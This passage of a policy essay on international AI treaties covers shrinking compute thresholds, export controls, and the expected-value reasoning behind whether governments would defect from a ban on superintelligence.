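In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that progress will make any fixed limit outdated. They suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing than before. But each cut brings more universities and ordinary businesses under the rule, which increases the number of capable actors and of people with a reason to oppose the rule. Export officials had the opposite problem with encryption, because faster computers kept forcing them to raise the permitted key length.

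Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods and rely on interviews and whistleblowers for enforcement. This part of their plan has no physical chokepoint. When the United States tried to make centrifuge research secret again in 1960, it mainly restricted its own scientists. A treaty that included China would avoid that weakness, but it would have to cover far more researchers, many of whom need only ideas and a modest number of chips.

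Cheaper training weakens control over a given level of capability much more than control over the most advanced models, because whoever has the most chips can use the same improved methods to build something stronger. Export controls could therefore keep slowing China's most advanced work while failing to stop today's capabilities from spreading, which is the distinction Toner draws.

### Does anyone gain by breaking a limit on AI?

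For chips and distilled answers, the gain from defecting is clear, since companies already spend heavily on both. For a ban on superintelligence, people disagree about whether defecting would bring any gain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that governments would expect unrestricted development to bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. Scher and colleagues think that such development would probably lead to human extinction, in which case the winner of the race would die too.

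Suppose a government would gain 10 units from building superintelligence first if it went well and lose 1,000 if it went catastrophically wrong. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%. A government that puts the chance at 10%, as many experts do according to Scher and colleagues, expects to lose 91 units by building it. A government that puts it at 0.1% expects to gain about 9. The two governments could agree on every fact about chips and inspections and still disagree about whether to sign an agreement.

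Holding back removes none of the danger of superintelligence if a rival will build it anyway. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him. Treaty inspections would aim to give each side a reason to stop believing that others will build superintelligence regardless. If everyone fears the technology, the problem is easier than an ordinary arms race, because nobody wants to be the only one to cheat. Otherwise, it is much the same.

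Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and that the great powers would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that any country leaving a treaty give four months' notice, a month more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. This would give the others just enough time to build a data centre if they already had the chips.
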